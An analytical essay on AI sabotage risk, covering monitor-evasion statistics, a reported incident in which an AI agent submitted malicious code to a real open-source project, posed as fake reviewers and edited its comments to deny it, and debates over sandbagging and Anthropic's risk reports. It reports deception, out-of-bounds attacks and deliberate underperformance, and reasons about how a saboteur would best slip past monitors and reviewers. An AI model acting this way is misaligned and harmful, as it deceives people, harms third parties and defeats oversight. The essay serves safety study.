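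If attempts are independent and each has a 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is about 50% (1 − 0.87⁵). The chance that all five succeed is about 4 in 100,000 (0.13⁵). A model with this stealth rate would therefore have a fair chance of planting one harmful change if it could keep trying, but would almost never complete a plan that needed five successes in a row.

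The 50% figure assumes that the model can carry on after failing. That is reasonable if the model didn't complete the side task and nobody noticed, but much less reasonable if the monitor flagged it. The LinuxArena results without extended thinking make it possible to roughly separate these two kinds of failure.

In that setting, Mythos 5.1 completed the side task in about 50% of attempts and did so undetected in about 22%. The monitor therefore missed about 44% of the completed side tasks, which is much more worrying than the overall rate of 22%.

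The remaining 50% of attempts were unfinished, and the monitor may have flagged some of those as well. If it flagged none of them, a model that keeps trying until it succeeds or gets caught would have a 22 ÷ (22 + 28), or 44%, chance of succeeding first. If the monitor flagged all of them, the model would get only one try, with a 22% chance of success. Calculating the chance of at least one success in five attempts as 1 − 0.78^5 gives 71%, which is too high because it includes attempts made after the monitor has caught the model.

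Independence is also a poor assumption. Anthropic noted in both June and July that stealth successes were concentrated in a small number of tasks. In an extreme case, a model might succeed every time at four of SHADE-Arena's 24 tasks and never at the other 20. Its stealth rate would be 16.7%, but it could repeat any of the four indefinitely without getting caught, and retrying the others would never work.

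Real results are unlikely to be that tidy, but the example shows why an average rate can be reassuring about a randomly assigned task yet reveal little about a task the model chooses itself. A saboteur that could tell which tasks were easy would be far more dangerous than its stealth rate suggests.

### Attempting only when confident

The standard side-task tests don't measure how well a model chooses when to act. Anthropic's April risk update lists "careful and decisive action" as a relevant capability, alongside opaque reasoning and secret keeping. The April system card included a variant of the side-task test related to this kind of action.

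In this variant, evaluators hand-wrote instructions encouraging the model to attempt the side task only when confident of success. According to *SHADE-Arena*, the model attempted the side task less often and evaded the monitor in a larger share of its attempts. Instructions that worked on one set of tasks didn't carry over to another.

An ordinary stealth rate can hide an improvement of this kind. Suppose a model attempts the side task in all of 100 runs and succeeds undetected in five. A more cautious version attempts it in only ten and succeeds undetected in four. Its stealth rate is lower, at 4% instead of 5%, but its success rate per attempt rises from 5% to 40%, and the monitor could have caught at most six attempts instead of 95. The cautious version is more dangerous for anyone worried about a patient saboteur.

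The instructions helped on only one of the two sets of tasks, which is mildly reassuring. If the model had a good general sense of when it could get past a monitor, they should have helped on both. The evaluators may instead have found wording that happened to suit one set. But they wrote the instructions by hand, before the automated search that greatly raised the September rates, so the April result could be another underestimate.

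The test also covers only half of the choice, because the evaluators had picked the target and a missed opportunity cost the model nothing.

### Acting once in a hundred times

A model could also try to escape notice by doing something harmful in only a tiny share of conversations. It might then never do it during an audit but still do it many times once deployed.

To see whether models can do this deliberately, Anthropic ran its own version of a test that Serrano and colleagues published in 2026. Evaluators ask the model to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name in a program, 1% of the time. They run the same request thousands of times and count how often the model takes the action. Each run is separate, so the model can't keep a tally and act on every hundredth request.

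Doing something only one time in a hundred is harder for a model than it sounds. A person could roll dice, but a model that sees the same request each time tends to make the same decision, and the sensible decision about something that should happen only 1% of the time is usually not to do it.

Anthropic tried five settings with 4,000 samples in each. In two of them, the evaluators gave the model either a source of randomness or a procedure for producing it. All the models took the action at least occasionally in these two settings, though Mythos 5.1 did so less than 1% of the time in both. In the other three settings, the models had to produce randomness on their own, and no model tested, including Mythos 5.1, ever took the action.

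The transcripts show some of what went wrong. When Mythos 5.1 had to produce its own random text, most of it followed a single template, so the model kept getting the same few results. When the setting only hinted at using a strategy, it usually named a number without using any method, or reasoned that a 1% event was unlikely and declined. Mythos 5 sometimes reconsidered and switched to another method, even when its first method indicated that it should act.

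A model acting at the 1% target would be expected to act 40 times in 4,000 samples, so these models, which never acted, couldn't hit the target without help. Their true rate could still be above zero. If a model acts with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no actions in 4,000 samples is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4000), so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.075%, or roughly one action in 1,300 requests.

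Even at 0.075%, a model would act about 7,500 times in 10 million requests. A model that acted only once in 10,000 requests would act about 1,000 times in the same deployment, and would have a 67% chance of getting through all 4,000 test samples without acting. There is no sign that any model does this, but a test of this size couldn't rule it out.

In some settings, models acted less often than they were asked to. Anthropic says this is not reassuring, because rarer actions are harder to catch with a fixed number of samples. The company is more reassured that no model found a working method by itself.

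That is reasonable evidence against one strategy. But the action was harmless and unrelated to any goal the models might have, so they may have performed below their ability. Anthropic also didn't report a search for better instructions like the one that had changed the stealth results. And a saboteur may not need randomness, since it could act only in a rare situation, as Anthropic's model with the memory file did.

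## The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, an AI agent decided on its own to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, where a person had to decide whether to accept the code. The attempt failed, but it is rare evidence of how a model reasons about a human reviewer when nobody has told it to deceive one. In Anthropic's side-task tests, by contrast, evaluators choose the harmful act and a program judges whether it looks suspicious.

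### The attempt on an open-source project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

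Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, were involved. That rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this in a new run, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent, which left material on GitHub that later agents found and used.

This agent had noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news report on Anthropic's assessment, the agent expected the machine to download whatever the agent put in a particular project there. The project belonged to developers who were not involved in the test.

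The agent submitted a pull request containing malicious code, researched the project's maintainers and used false identities to press for approval. It also tried to get people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code directly.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent publicly denied this and edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It then used another false identity to claim that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The maintainer refused the change. The agent was still pressing for approval when it used up its token budget.

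AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour and has found no evidence of real-world harm.

### The conditions of the test

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people or manipulate anyone. No monitor designed for the test checked the runs in real time.

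Some of the tasks were also misconfigured. In the most serious run, the instructions wrongly put the intended route into the network off limits, so the agent had no permitted way to succeed. It tried permitted methods before it turned to GitHub. But AISI found that the misconfiguration didn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents in some other runs also went out of bounds despite having correct instructions.

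The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. He has a point about the internet access, which AISI chose to provide. The conditions explain the deception less well, because an agent with an internet connection and a hard task could still have asked for help, stopped, or submitted its code without inventing people to praise it.

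AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI then tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designed the tests, and was able to resume most of its evaluation work by 1 October.

### What the agent did well and badly

The agent's reasoning about the maintainer is the most impressive part of the record. It evidently realised that its own denial would do little to convince the maintainer and that a second opinion would do more. Excerpts from AISI's technical report quoted by Willison show that it also planned to make the endorsement look like independent feedback. To do that, it had to predict what the maintainer would infer from comments by two apparently separate people.

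But that is general knowledge about how people judge evidence, which the agent could also have applied to a restaurant review. The excerpts don't show it working out which lines this maintainer would read closely, what he or she knew about the code, or which mistakes had gone unnoticed in the project before.

The agent chose a bad target. It found the project by searching GitHub for things that matched the theme of the exercise, but the project had no connection to the test network. If the maintainer had merged the code, the agent would have put real users at risk and been no closer to finishing its task. A subtle saboteur must pick an opportunity worth the risk, and this agent had failed to do that before anyone looked at its work.

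The evidence on technical skill is mixed. Some of the malicious code worked, briefly giving the agent access to an isolated environment, but an outsider was testing the code there because it looked malicious.

It isn't clear how suspicious the pull request looked by itself. SC Media reported that Demir's warning was about the pull request, while Bot Mutiny says the outsider had run other code that the agent had uploaded. If Bot Mutiny is right, the rest of the agent's campaign may have exposed the pull request, and a less conspicuous attempt with the same code might have gone unnoticed for longer.

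The agent kept its two false identities roughly consistent, since both said the code was harmless. That didn't help much once somebody had run some of the code, because the agent could edit its comments but couldn't change what an independent person had already seen.

The agent also planned at length. AISI's timeline covers about 34 hours and several approaches, and the agent considered starting again under a new identity after the warning. However, it wrote its plans in its chain of thought, and anyone reading that at the time could have seen that it was deceiving the maintainer. The incident therefore provides little evidence about opaque reasoning or secret keeping.

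### Social pressure and subtle code

An attacker can use social pressure to try to make a reviewer less careful or more willing to approve code, or can write subtle code meant to survive a careful reading. The XZ backdoor's author did both, but the two methods require different abilities, and success at one is weak evidence of ability at the other.

Social pressure can also make sabotage harder to hide, because every message gives the reviewer another claim to check and another reason to wonder why a stranger is so insistent. A change submitted with an ordinary description and no lobbying gives the reviewer much less to question. The agent's campaign seems to have turned a decision about one pull request into a public argument about malware.

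If an agent worked inside a company, its colleagues would know which system had written the change, and invented supporters would be harder to explain. A plausible description and good answers to technical questions would probably help the agent more. The incident is therefore better evidence of how a model might manipulate strangers than of how it would get a hidden flaw past a colleague.

The failure is only partly reassuring. AISI said that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance. The maintainer might have refused the change even without Demir's warning, but nobody can tell. Demir was not responsible for approving it, and many small projects won't have an outsider who tests suspicious code and speaks up.

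### Whether the model thought the maintainer was real

During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and described them as part of the simulation. If it believed this, the incident would be weaker evidence that the model was willing to deceive real people. The model's belief would matter less for judging its ability, because the maintainer was real either way.

Anthropic tested this by replaying the transcript from different points without a live internet connection. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a warning about possible harm to real people into the model's existing chain of thought.

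Once the attack was under way, similar information made little difference. Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays from the middle or end of the attack, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" may explain this.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate investigation by AISI. Whenever the full record of a long task no longer fits in an agent's context, the agent summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 then continued from the edited summary, while a second model simulated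 the results of its actions.

With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in all 25 samples. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. "Continued" includes preparing a harmful action as well as attempting one, so in some samples the agent may not have submitted anything.

They also asked Mythos 5 directly about the situation, using the same summaries. After about four additions on average, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It could evidently draw the right conclusion when asked, but it didn't act on that conclusion during the task.

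When Mythos 5 did say that the maintainer was simulated, its arguments were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. One was that a simulated exercise must have a solution, so the person in the way must be part of it. All the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than the other models did, including less capable ones from Anthropic.

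The researchers interpret this as "motivated reasoning", in which a model favours conclusions that let it carry on with its task. A simpler explanation is that Mythos 5 had good reason to expect simulated things in a cyber range and gave that expectation too much weight. That would account for the one-sided mistakes, but not for why it kept attacking after receiving information that led it, when asked, to say the person was real. The researchers' explanation fits that result better, although they didn't have access to the training data they would need to find the cause.

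Anthropic reached a similar view in September about four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed individual results from that run to separate copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

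In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Its readings of Mythos 5's internal state weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with that state or overstated the model's confidence. The readings did not show that Mythos 5 knew the truth and was lying.

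Mythos 5 probably never settled the question on the evidence. Its description of the maintainer allowed it to continue, and it had little reason to examine that description while it was making progress. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning could make the same mistake. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read reasoning after the fact, would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's account led them to treat the environment as simulated.

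### Other models in similar situations

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated cyber challenges, each with a target that the model had permission to attack. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else, such as an open-source maintainer. When a model did not try this, the researchers looked in its chain of thought for the main reason.

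| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
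| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom probably mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that one wouldn't work. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 that reasoned the same way might try more often. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because it ran out of context in 153 of its 200 runs.

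Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code only once in 300 runs in this setting. But when the researchers gave it the summary from the original incident, with the attack already under way, it often continued. It did so even when it had information that led it to say, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. This fits Anthropic's idea of momentum. It also suggests that a model that rarely starts something harmful might still continue it after taking over another agent's notes. The agents at AISI had begun to take over another agent's work in this way when they used what an earlier agent had left on GitHub.

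### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, complicates all of these comparisons because it can push the results in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more freely, expecting no harm. It may hold back if it thinks researchers are testing its behaviour.

GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) still treats the attacks as a concern because the model had no permission for them even within the simulation.

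Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of its runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended and respects limits. Later Claude models considered this much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the later models were better behaved or better at recognising when researchers were checking their behaviour.

A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic obtained this figure from its readings of the model's internal states.

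For later models, Anthropic used the stricter measure that gave 35% for Mythos 5.1. It counts only transcripts that link awareness of a test to a choice the model made. By this measure, cheema reports rates of 32% for Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5.

Recognising a test is a limited form of reasoning about an observer. A model that behaves better whenever it suspects a test only has to judge whether somebody is checking, but to get a flaw past a code reviewer, it would need to predict what the reviewer would find. The limited ability could still seriously undermine safety testing, because a model that used it well could pass audits without knowing anything about an auditor's habits.

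### Learning what a grader wants

During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. The grader can be a set of tests, another model or a person. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so a model might learn either to do the tasks well or to work out what the grader rewards and produce that.

There is some evidence that models represent a grader internally without mentioning it. The Institute for Security and Technology describes one case in which Mythos Preview reasoned about a grader without writing that reasoning down, and Anthropic's readings of Mythos 5.1 also included a grader the model hadn't mentioned. Such readings can include plausible guesses, and these examples don't establish how often this happens or whether it changes what the model does.

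*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July study by Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested the effect on behaviour more directly. It starts from a problem with the obvious experiment. If researchers teach a model that its grader prefers one style of Python code, and the model begins to write in that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users want that style too.

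They therefore taught each model that the grader rewarded one thing and that users or developers wanted another, by training it further on synthetic documents instead of putting these beliefs in a prompt. The model then had to favour one side, and its choice showed which had more influence.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a single training run. Later versions sided with the grader more often. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader, at least in that run. The run included no safety training, which limits how far the result applies to a released model.

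The study measured what o3 did after researchers told it the grader's preferences, not how well it could discover them by itself. A saboteur facing an unfamiliar reviewer would have to discover what that reviewer overlooks, since reviewers rarely disclose it.

### Graders and code reviewers

A grader is much easier for a model to learn about than a person. It may score the model's work many thousands of times in training, often by the same rules, and each score changes the model slightly. The model can learn to satisfy the grader without forming an explicit idea of how the grader works. A human code reviewer may give an agent only a few comments a week, and those comments depend on how busy the reviewer is, which part of the system they know best and whether something similar went wrong last month.

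A wrong guess about a reviewer also carries a greater penalty, since it may start an investigation, whereas a model that guesses wrongly about a grader gets a low score and tries again. A habit of trying whatever might score well would therefore be useful in training but dangerous for a model that needed to stay unnoticed. The agent in the AISI incident behaved much more like a model in training, since it tried one approach after another and continued after somebody had publicly identified its malware.

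The gap is smaller when the reviewer is also a model. An automated reviewer with fixed instructions may resemble a grader from the writing model's training, and it may respond similarly to similar code. The writing model's experience with graders could then be useful against the reviewer. This is only a possibility, because neither the o3 study nor the internal readings compared a model's predictions with what a reviewer later flagged.

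A useful test would be to have a model predict, before an ordinary code review, which honest mistakes a particular reviewer will notice. Researchers would compare its predictions with the reviewer's comments, and with a simple guess based on how often reviewers notice each kind of mistake. If the model did no better than the simple guess, it could predict what reviewers notice in general but little about what that reviewer notices in particular.

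In such a test, Mythos 5 would have had trouble predicting what its reviewer would notice, because it often couldn't tell what kind of reviewer it had. The GitHub project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which is common in projects run by people. In AISI's follow-up, the model's most frequent invalid argument was that this file showed the maintainer was an AI agent or an invented character.

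## Anthropic's argument that its models lack strong covert capabilities

During the AISI incident, Mythos 5 wrote out its plan to deceive the maintainer. Anthropic's case for the safety of its models assumes that a model would normally write out such a plan, and that one trying to undermine the company in secret would leave signs that somebody would find. The company has made versions of this argument in risk reports from October 2025 and February, April and August 2026. The conclusion has hardly changed, but the reasons for it have, because some of the earlier reasons don't hold for newer models.

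### From unreliable work to limits on concealment

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) covers Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wrote it as practice for safety commitments it might have to meet later, and released it with two reviews, one by Anthropic staff and one by METR. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially when it had to work alone for more than tens of minutes. Anthropic also claimed that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to, and that it probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

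Opus 4 sometimes got two-digit arithmetic wrong, called functions that didn't exist, and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had made up. A model this unreliable would presumably bungle a complicated plan often enough for someone to notice. Anthropic was less sure of its three tests of sabotage ability, and thought better instructions could noticeably raise the scores.

Anthropic also expected the argument to stop holding, because models in the relatively near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of the assessments it relied on. It had already seen warning signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which seemed to recognise some tests, and it left both models out of the report.

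By February, when the model was Claude Opus 4.6, unreliability had become a minor part of Anthropic's argument. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* still mentioned mistakes with dates and accidentally deleted files, but called them "indirect but non-negligible" evidence. Two of the report's four main claims were now about concealment. It claimed that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's assessment, and that the model's limited opaque reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious harm very difficult under the company's monitoring.

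In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic treated opaque reasoning, secret keeping and well-timed action as separate abilities. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

This change made the argument harder to check, because a model's ability to hide things shows up mainly in tests designed to find it or when an attempt to hide something fails, while unreliability is visible in everyday work.

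### The August claim and what depends on it

The August report covers events up to 15 July 2026 and deals mainly with Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic's first claim is that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight.

Anthropic's evidence is that its models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping a subject out of the chain of thought, disguising harmful actions, and acting only at well-chosen moments. The models do sometimes complete hidden side tasks without the monitor flagging them, so the claim is only that they lack strong covert capabilities, meaning ones good enough to invalidate the rest of Anthropic's evidence.

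To see how much rests on this, it helps to look at how Anthropic breaks down the risk. It considers three kinds of misalignment: kinds it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across many situations (pervasive), and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations (context-dependent). For each kind, the risk is

risk = p × h × u

where p is the probability that the misalignment exists, h is the harm to expect if it does, and u is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The total is the sum over all three kinds. Anthropic uses verbal ratings instead of numbers:

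| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Probability high, expected harm low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Probability very low | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm low | Low |

Several of these ratings depend on the claim about covert capabilities. Anthropic considers unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, partly because it has seen no sign of it in earlier models, in its alignment assessments or in everyday use. This lack of signs is good evidence only if a misaligned model would have shown them. The safeguards also work largely by detecting bad behaviour, so they would prevent less harm from a model that was good at hiding it.

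If the claim were false, more than one factor would rise at once. Suppose, using invented figures, that the probability of pervasive misalignment is 1% and that safeguards would miss 30% of the harm. The product is 0.3%. If models turned out to be good at concealment, the estimates might have to rise to 10% and 90%, and the product would be 9%. The risk would be 30 times as high, although neither estimate had risen more than tenfold. Multiplying several low ratings can therefore understate the risk when the same belief supports all of them.

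In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to contain pervasive misalignment, arguing that such misalignment would already have gone undetected. He also reports that Anthropic says many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities.

### What the reports conclude about code backdoors

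All four reports consider backdoors in code that would help future misaligned models, but none treats them as the most worrying route to catastrophe. In the pilot, Anthropic found similar, low levels of risk across several routes, and it was least able to rule out a model leaking the company's private information. In August it concluded that for every route it had identified, including backdoors, either the harm was unlikely or its safeguards would probably catch the problem in time.

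In its August argument, Anthropic separates threats that people could reverse from those they couldn't. The irreversible ones are mainly a model copying itself out of the company and a hidden, unauthorised copy running inside it. A backdoor is reversible, since people can remove it once they know about it. For reversible threats, Anthropic argues that a model inclined to cause harm would probably try several times, that many of the attempts would happen where the company was monitoring, and that the company would notice at least one and act.

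The chance of catching a model that attempts sabotage depends mostly on how many times it tries. Suppose 90% of its attempts are monitored, and monitoring catches 80% of those. Any single attempt then has a 72% chance of being caught, so a model that tries only once has a 28% chance of going unnoticed. If it tries five times and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one is about 99.8%.

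A backdoor is one of the harder cases for this argument because it might need only one attempt. Even five attempts might not make detection much more likely if they all used a kind of flaw that the monitor tends to miss. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic already sees and tolerates some misbehaviour in its models, so even if it noticed an early sign of deliberate sabotage, it might mistake it for more of the same.

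### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated this risk as very low in February, April and June. The summary of the June system card for Mythos 5 originally listed it as "low", but Anthropic corrected that on 25 June to match the rest of the document. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to low.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes two disclosures. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three cases, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave them internet access. AISI reported its own incident on 4 August. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from AISI when the risk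 report came out ten days later.

Anthropic thought the evidence could still support a rating of "very low", and chose the higher one mainly because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz agrees that the uncertainty justifies the higher rating. He also points out that the report rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, one component of the total, as low. The overall rating can't sensibly be lower than a component's, so "very low" was hard to defend anyway.

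The incidents weren't evidence of strong covert capabilities. But Anthropic didn't notice conspicuous attacks on real systems while they were happening, and its argument assumes that it would notice much less conspicuous behaviour.

### Failing the test on purpose

Mowshowitz thinks the claim about covert capabilities is probably true for now. But he objects that the evidence for it comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities could recognise an evaluation and deliberately do badly.

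A poor score is weaker evidence that a model lacks strong covert capabilities if a capable model would be likely to fake one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having these capabilities before the test, and a model without them always scores poorly. If a capable model would always try its best, a poor score rules the capabilities out. If it would fake a poor score half the time, a poor score lowers the chance from 5% to about 2.6%. If it would always fake one, the chance stays at 5%.

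Anthropic has been answering this objection since the pilot report, and some of its answers hold up better now than others. In 2025 it pointed out that it had trained Opus 4 hard to complete tasks, so the model would have had to resist that training to underperform on purpose. Seeming unreliable would also have been a poor strategy for a scheming model, because Anthropic gives unreliable models less work and less access to its systems.

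Both answers were about reliability, and neither works well for concealment. Anthropic doesn't normally train its models to be good saboteurs. In February, it said that no part of Opus 4.6's training was designed to raise or lower its scores on the sabotage tests. A model that seemed bad at keeping secrets also wouldn't lose any work, and would probably get more, since the company would trust it more. So as Anthropic came to rely less on its models' unreliability, it also lost two of its better replies to the sandbagging objection.

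Anthropic has partly replaced one of them with its June experiment, in which it trained Mythos 5 on successful sabotage. If the model had been hiding a well-developed skill, this training might have brought it out. The training helped less than better instructions did, which is mildly reassuring. But a model determined to sandbag might resist a small amount of training, and Anthropic hasn't shown how much would be enough.

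### Would an earlier model have given the game away?

A stronger reply is that Claude models have improved gradually from one to the next. If sandbagging explained their poor scores, models would have had to go straight from lacking an ability to having it, wanting to hide it, and hiding it well. Gradual improvement would probably have produced a model in between that tried to hide its ability and did so badly, but Anthropic has reported no such model.

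This is a good argument if each model is only a little more capable than the last. It suits Model 2, which was a small step beyond Mythos 5, better than Mythos Preview, which was a much bigger jump from Opus 4.6. The limitations listed in the August report include sudden changes in ability or behaviour as models grow.

The trend is also difficult to measure. In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 succeeded on SHADE-Arena 18% of the time when the monitor could see its reasoning. In April, it reported 0–3% for the same model. The most likely explanation is that the test changed, as it later did for Mythos Preview, but such a large change in one model's score makes it hard to tell whether a new model continues a smooth trend.

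A low score is more ordinarily explained by testers failing to bring out what a model can do than by sandbagging, in which the model deliberately underperforms, though the two can look the same. In February, Anthropic said it had no confidence in one of its tests, of whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough to escape notice, because the company had clearly failed to bring out what the model could do.

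### Would the written reasoning show it?

The pilot report also argued from Opus 4's chain of thought, which Anthropic read during the sabotage tests. To fake incompetence, the model would have had to realise that it was in a test and decide to write openly about its side task so that the monitor would catch it, without mentioning the realisation or the decision in its reasoning. Anthropic doubted that this could happen reliably enough to explain the results.

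The argument is convincing for Opus 4. Part of it no longer holds for newer models, because Anthropic's own readings of their internal states suggest that they sometimes recognise a test without writing that they have. They would still need to act on this by failing the test deliberately. That takes less reasoning than planning sabotage, so models that can't do long opaque reasoning might still manage it.

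A further complication is that training probably discouraged Opus 4 somewhat from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Anthropic moved away from this with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. But it said in February that Opus 4.6 had learned early in training from transcripts by earlier models, in a chain going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Opus 4.6 could therefore have inherited a habit of omitting such content without any model choosing to hide it. Anthropic considers this an indirect incentive, and it is probably weak.

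### Transcripts and internal readings

Anthropic also argues that a model with hidden motives would reveal them elsewhere. It reviews large numbers of transcripts from training, testing and ordinary use, and has found no model systematically hiding what it can do. Its experience of deliberately training misaligned models also suggests that a model with a bad goal doesn't automatically conceal it. Models trained to lie about certain things usually admitted it when pressed, and in one case Anthropic had to add intensive adversarial training to stop a model from readily confessing its hidden aim.

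But most of those models were much weaker than Mythos 5, and Anthropic has since built a model whose behaviour an audit did miss, the one that waited for its memory file. A separate exercise used four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that had learned to be subtly misaligned. The automated audit rated all four as worse than the ordinary versions used for comparison, but a short manual review also found concerning behaviour in all four ordinary versions, which makes the result less impressive.

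Mowshowitz gives a more damaging example. By his account, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in the tests behind the three break-ins, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to review its records. Keeping transcripts is useful only if someone reads them with the right question in mind. But the review did find the break-ins, so records can expose a problem late, and that might still be soon enough for a backdoor that takes months to become useful.

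Internal readings are the most promising reply, because they don't depend on what the model writes or does. In February, Anthropic ran most of its important tests both normally and while suppressing internal features that could lead Opus 4.6 to believe it was in a test. If a model had been behaving well only because it recognised tests, removing that recognition should have made its behaviour worse. But researchers can suppress only the features they have found. Mowshowitz accepts that natural language autoencoders offer some further reassurance, though nobody has shown that they would reliably expose a sandbagging model.

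Some of these replies are also circular. Anthropic trusts its tests of covert capabilities partly because it has found no hidden motive for a model to fail them. It trusts that finding partly because the tests suggest that models couldn't hide a motive. A model with both the motive and the ability could pass both checks. Some evidence avoids this problem because it doesn't need the model's cooperation, such as internal readings, training a model to succeed at the test, and the gradual trend between generations. Each is imperfect, but a sandbagging model would have to defeat all of them. The claim is therefore more likely true than not for the models the August report covers, though Anthropic has less support for it than the same number of independent arguments would provide.

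### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed this argument since the pilot, when it raised its objection about "instinctual" reasoning. For the February report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read an unredacted version, then separately reviewed the 3 March revision. It also had private evidence from Anthropic, and it used its own measurement of the model's time horizon and early results from several unreleased evaluations. Independent measurements like these are a useful check on the claim that a model can't carry out long plans, but a weaker one on claims about concealment.

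METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers a different part of that month's company-wide risk report, on automated research. METR noted that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company was relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. By August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. This example concerns research ability rather than concealment, but it shows how quickly a claim that models can't do something may come to depend on judgement once they pass the tests.

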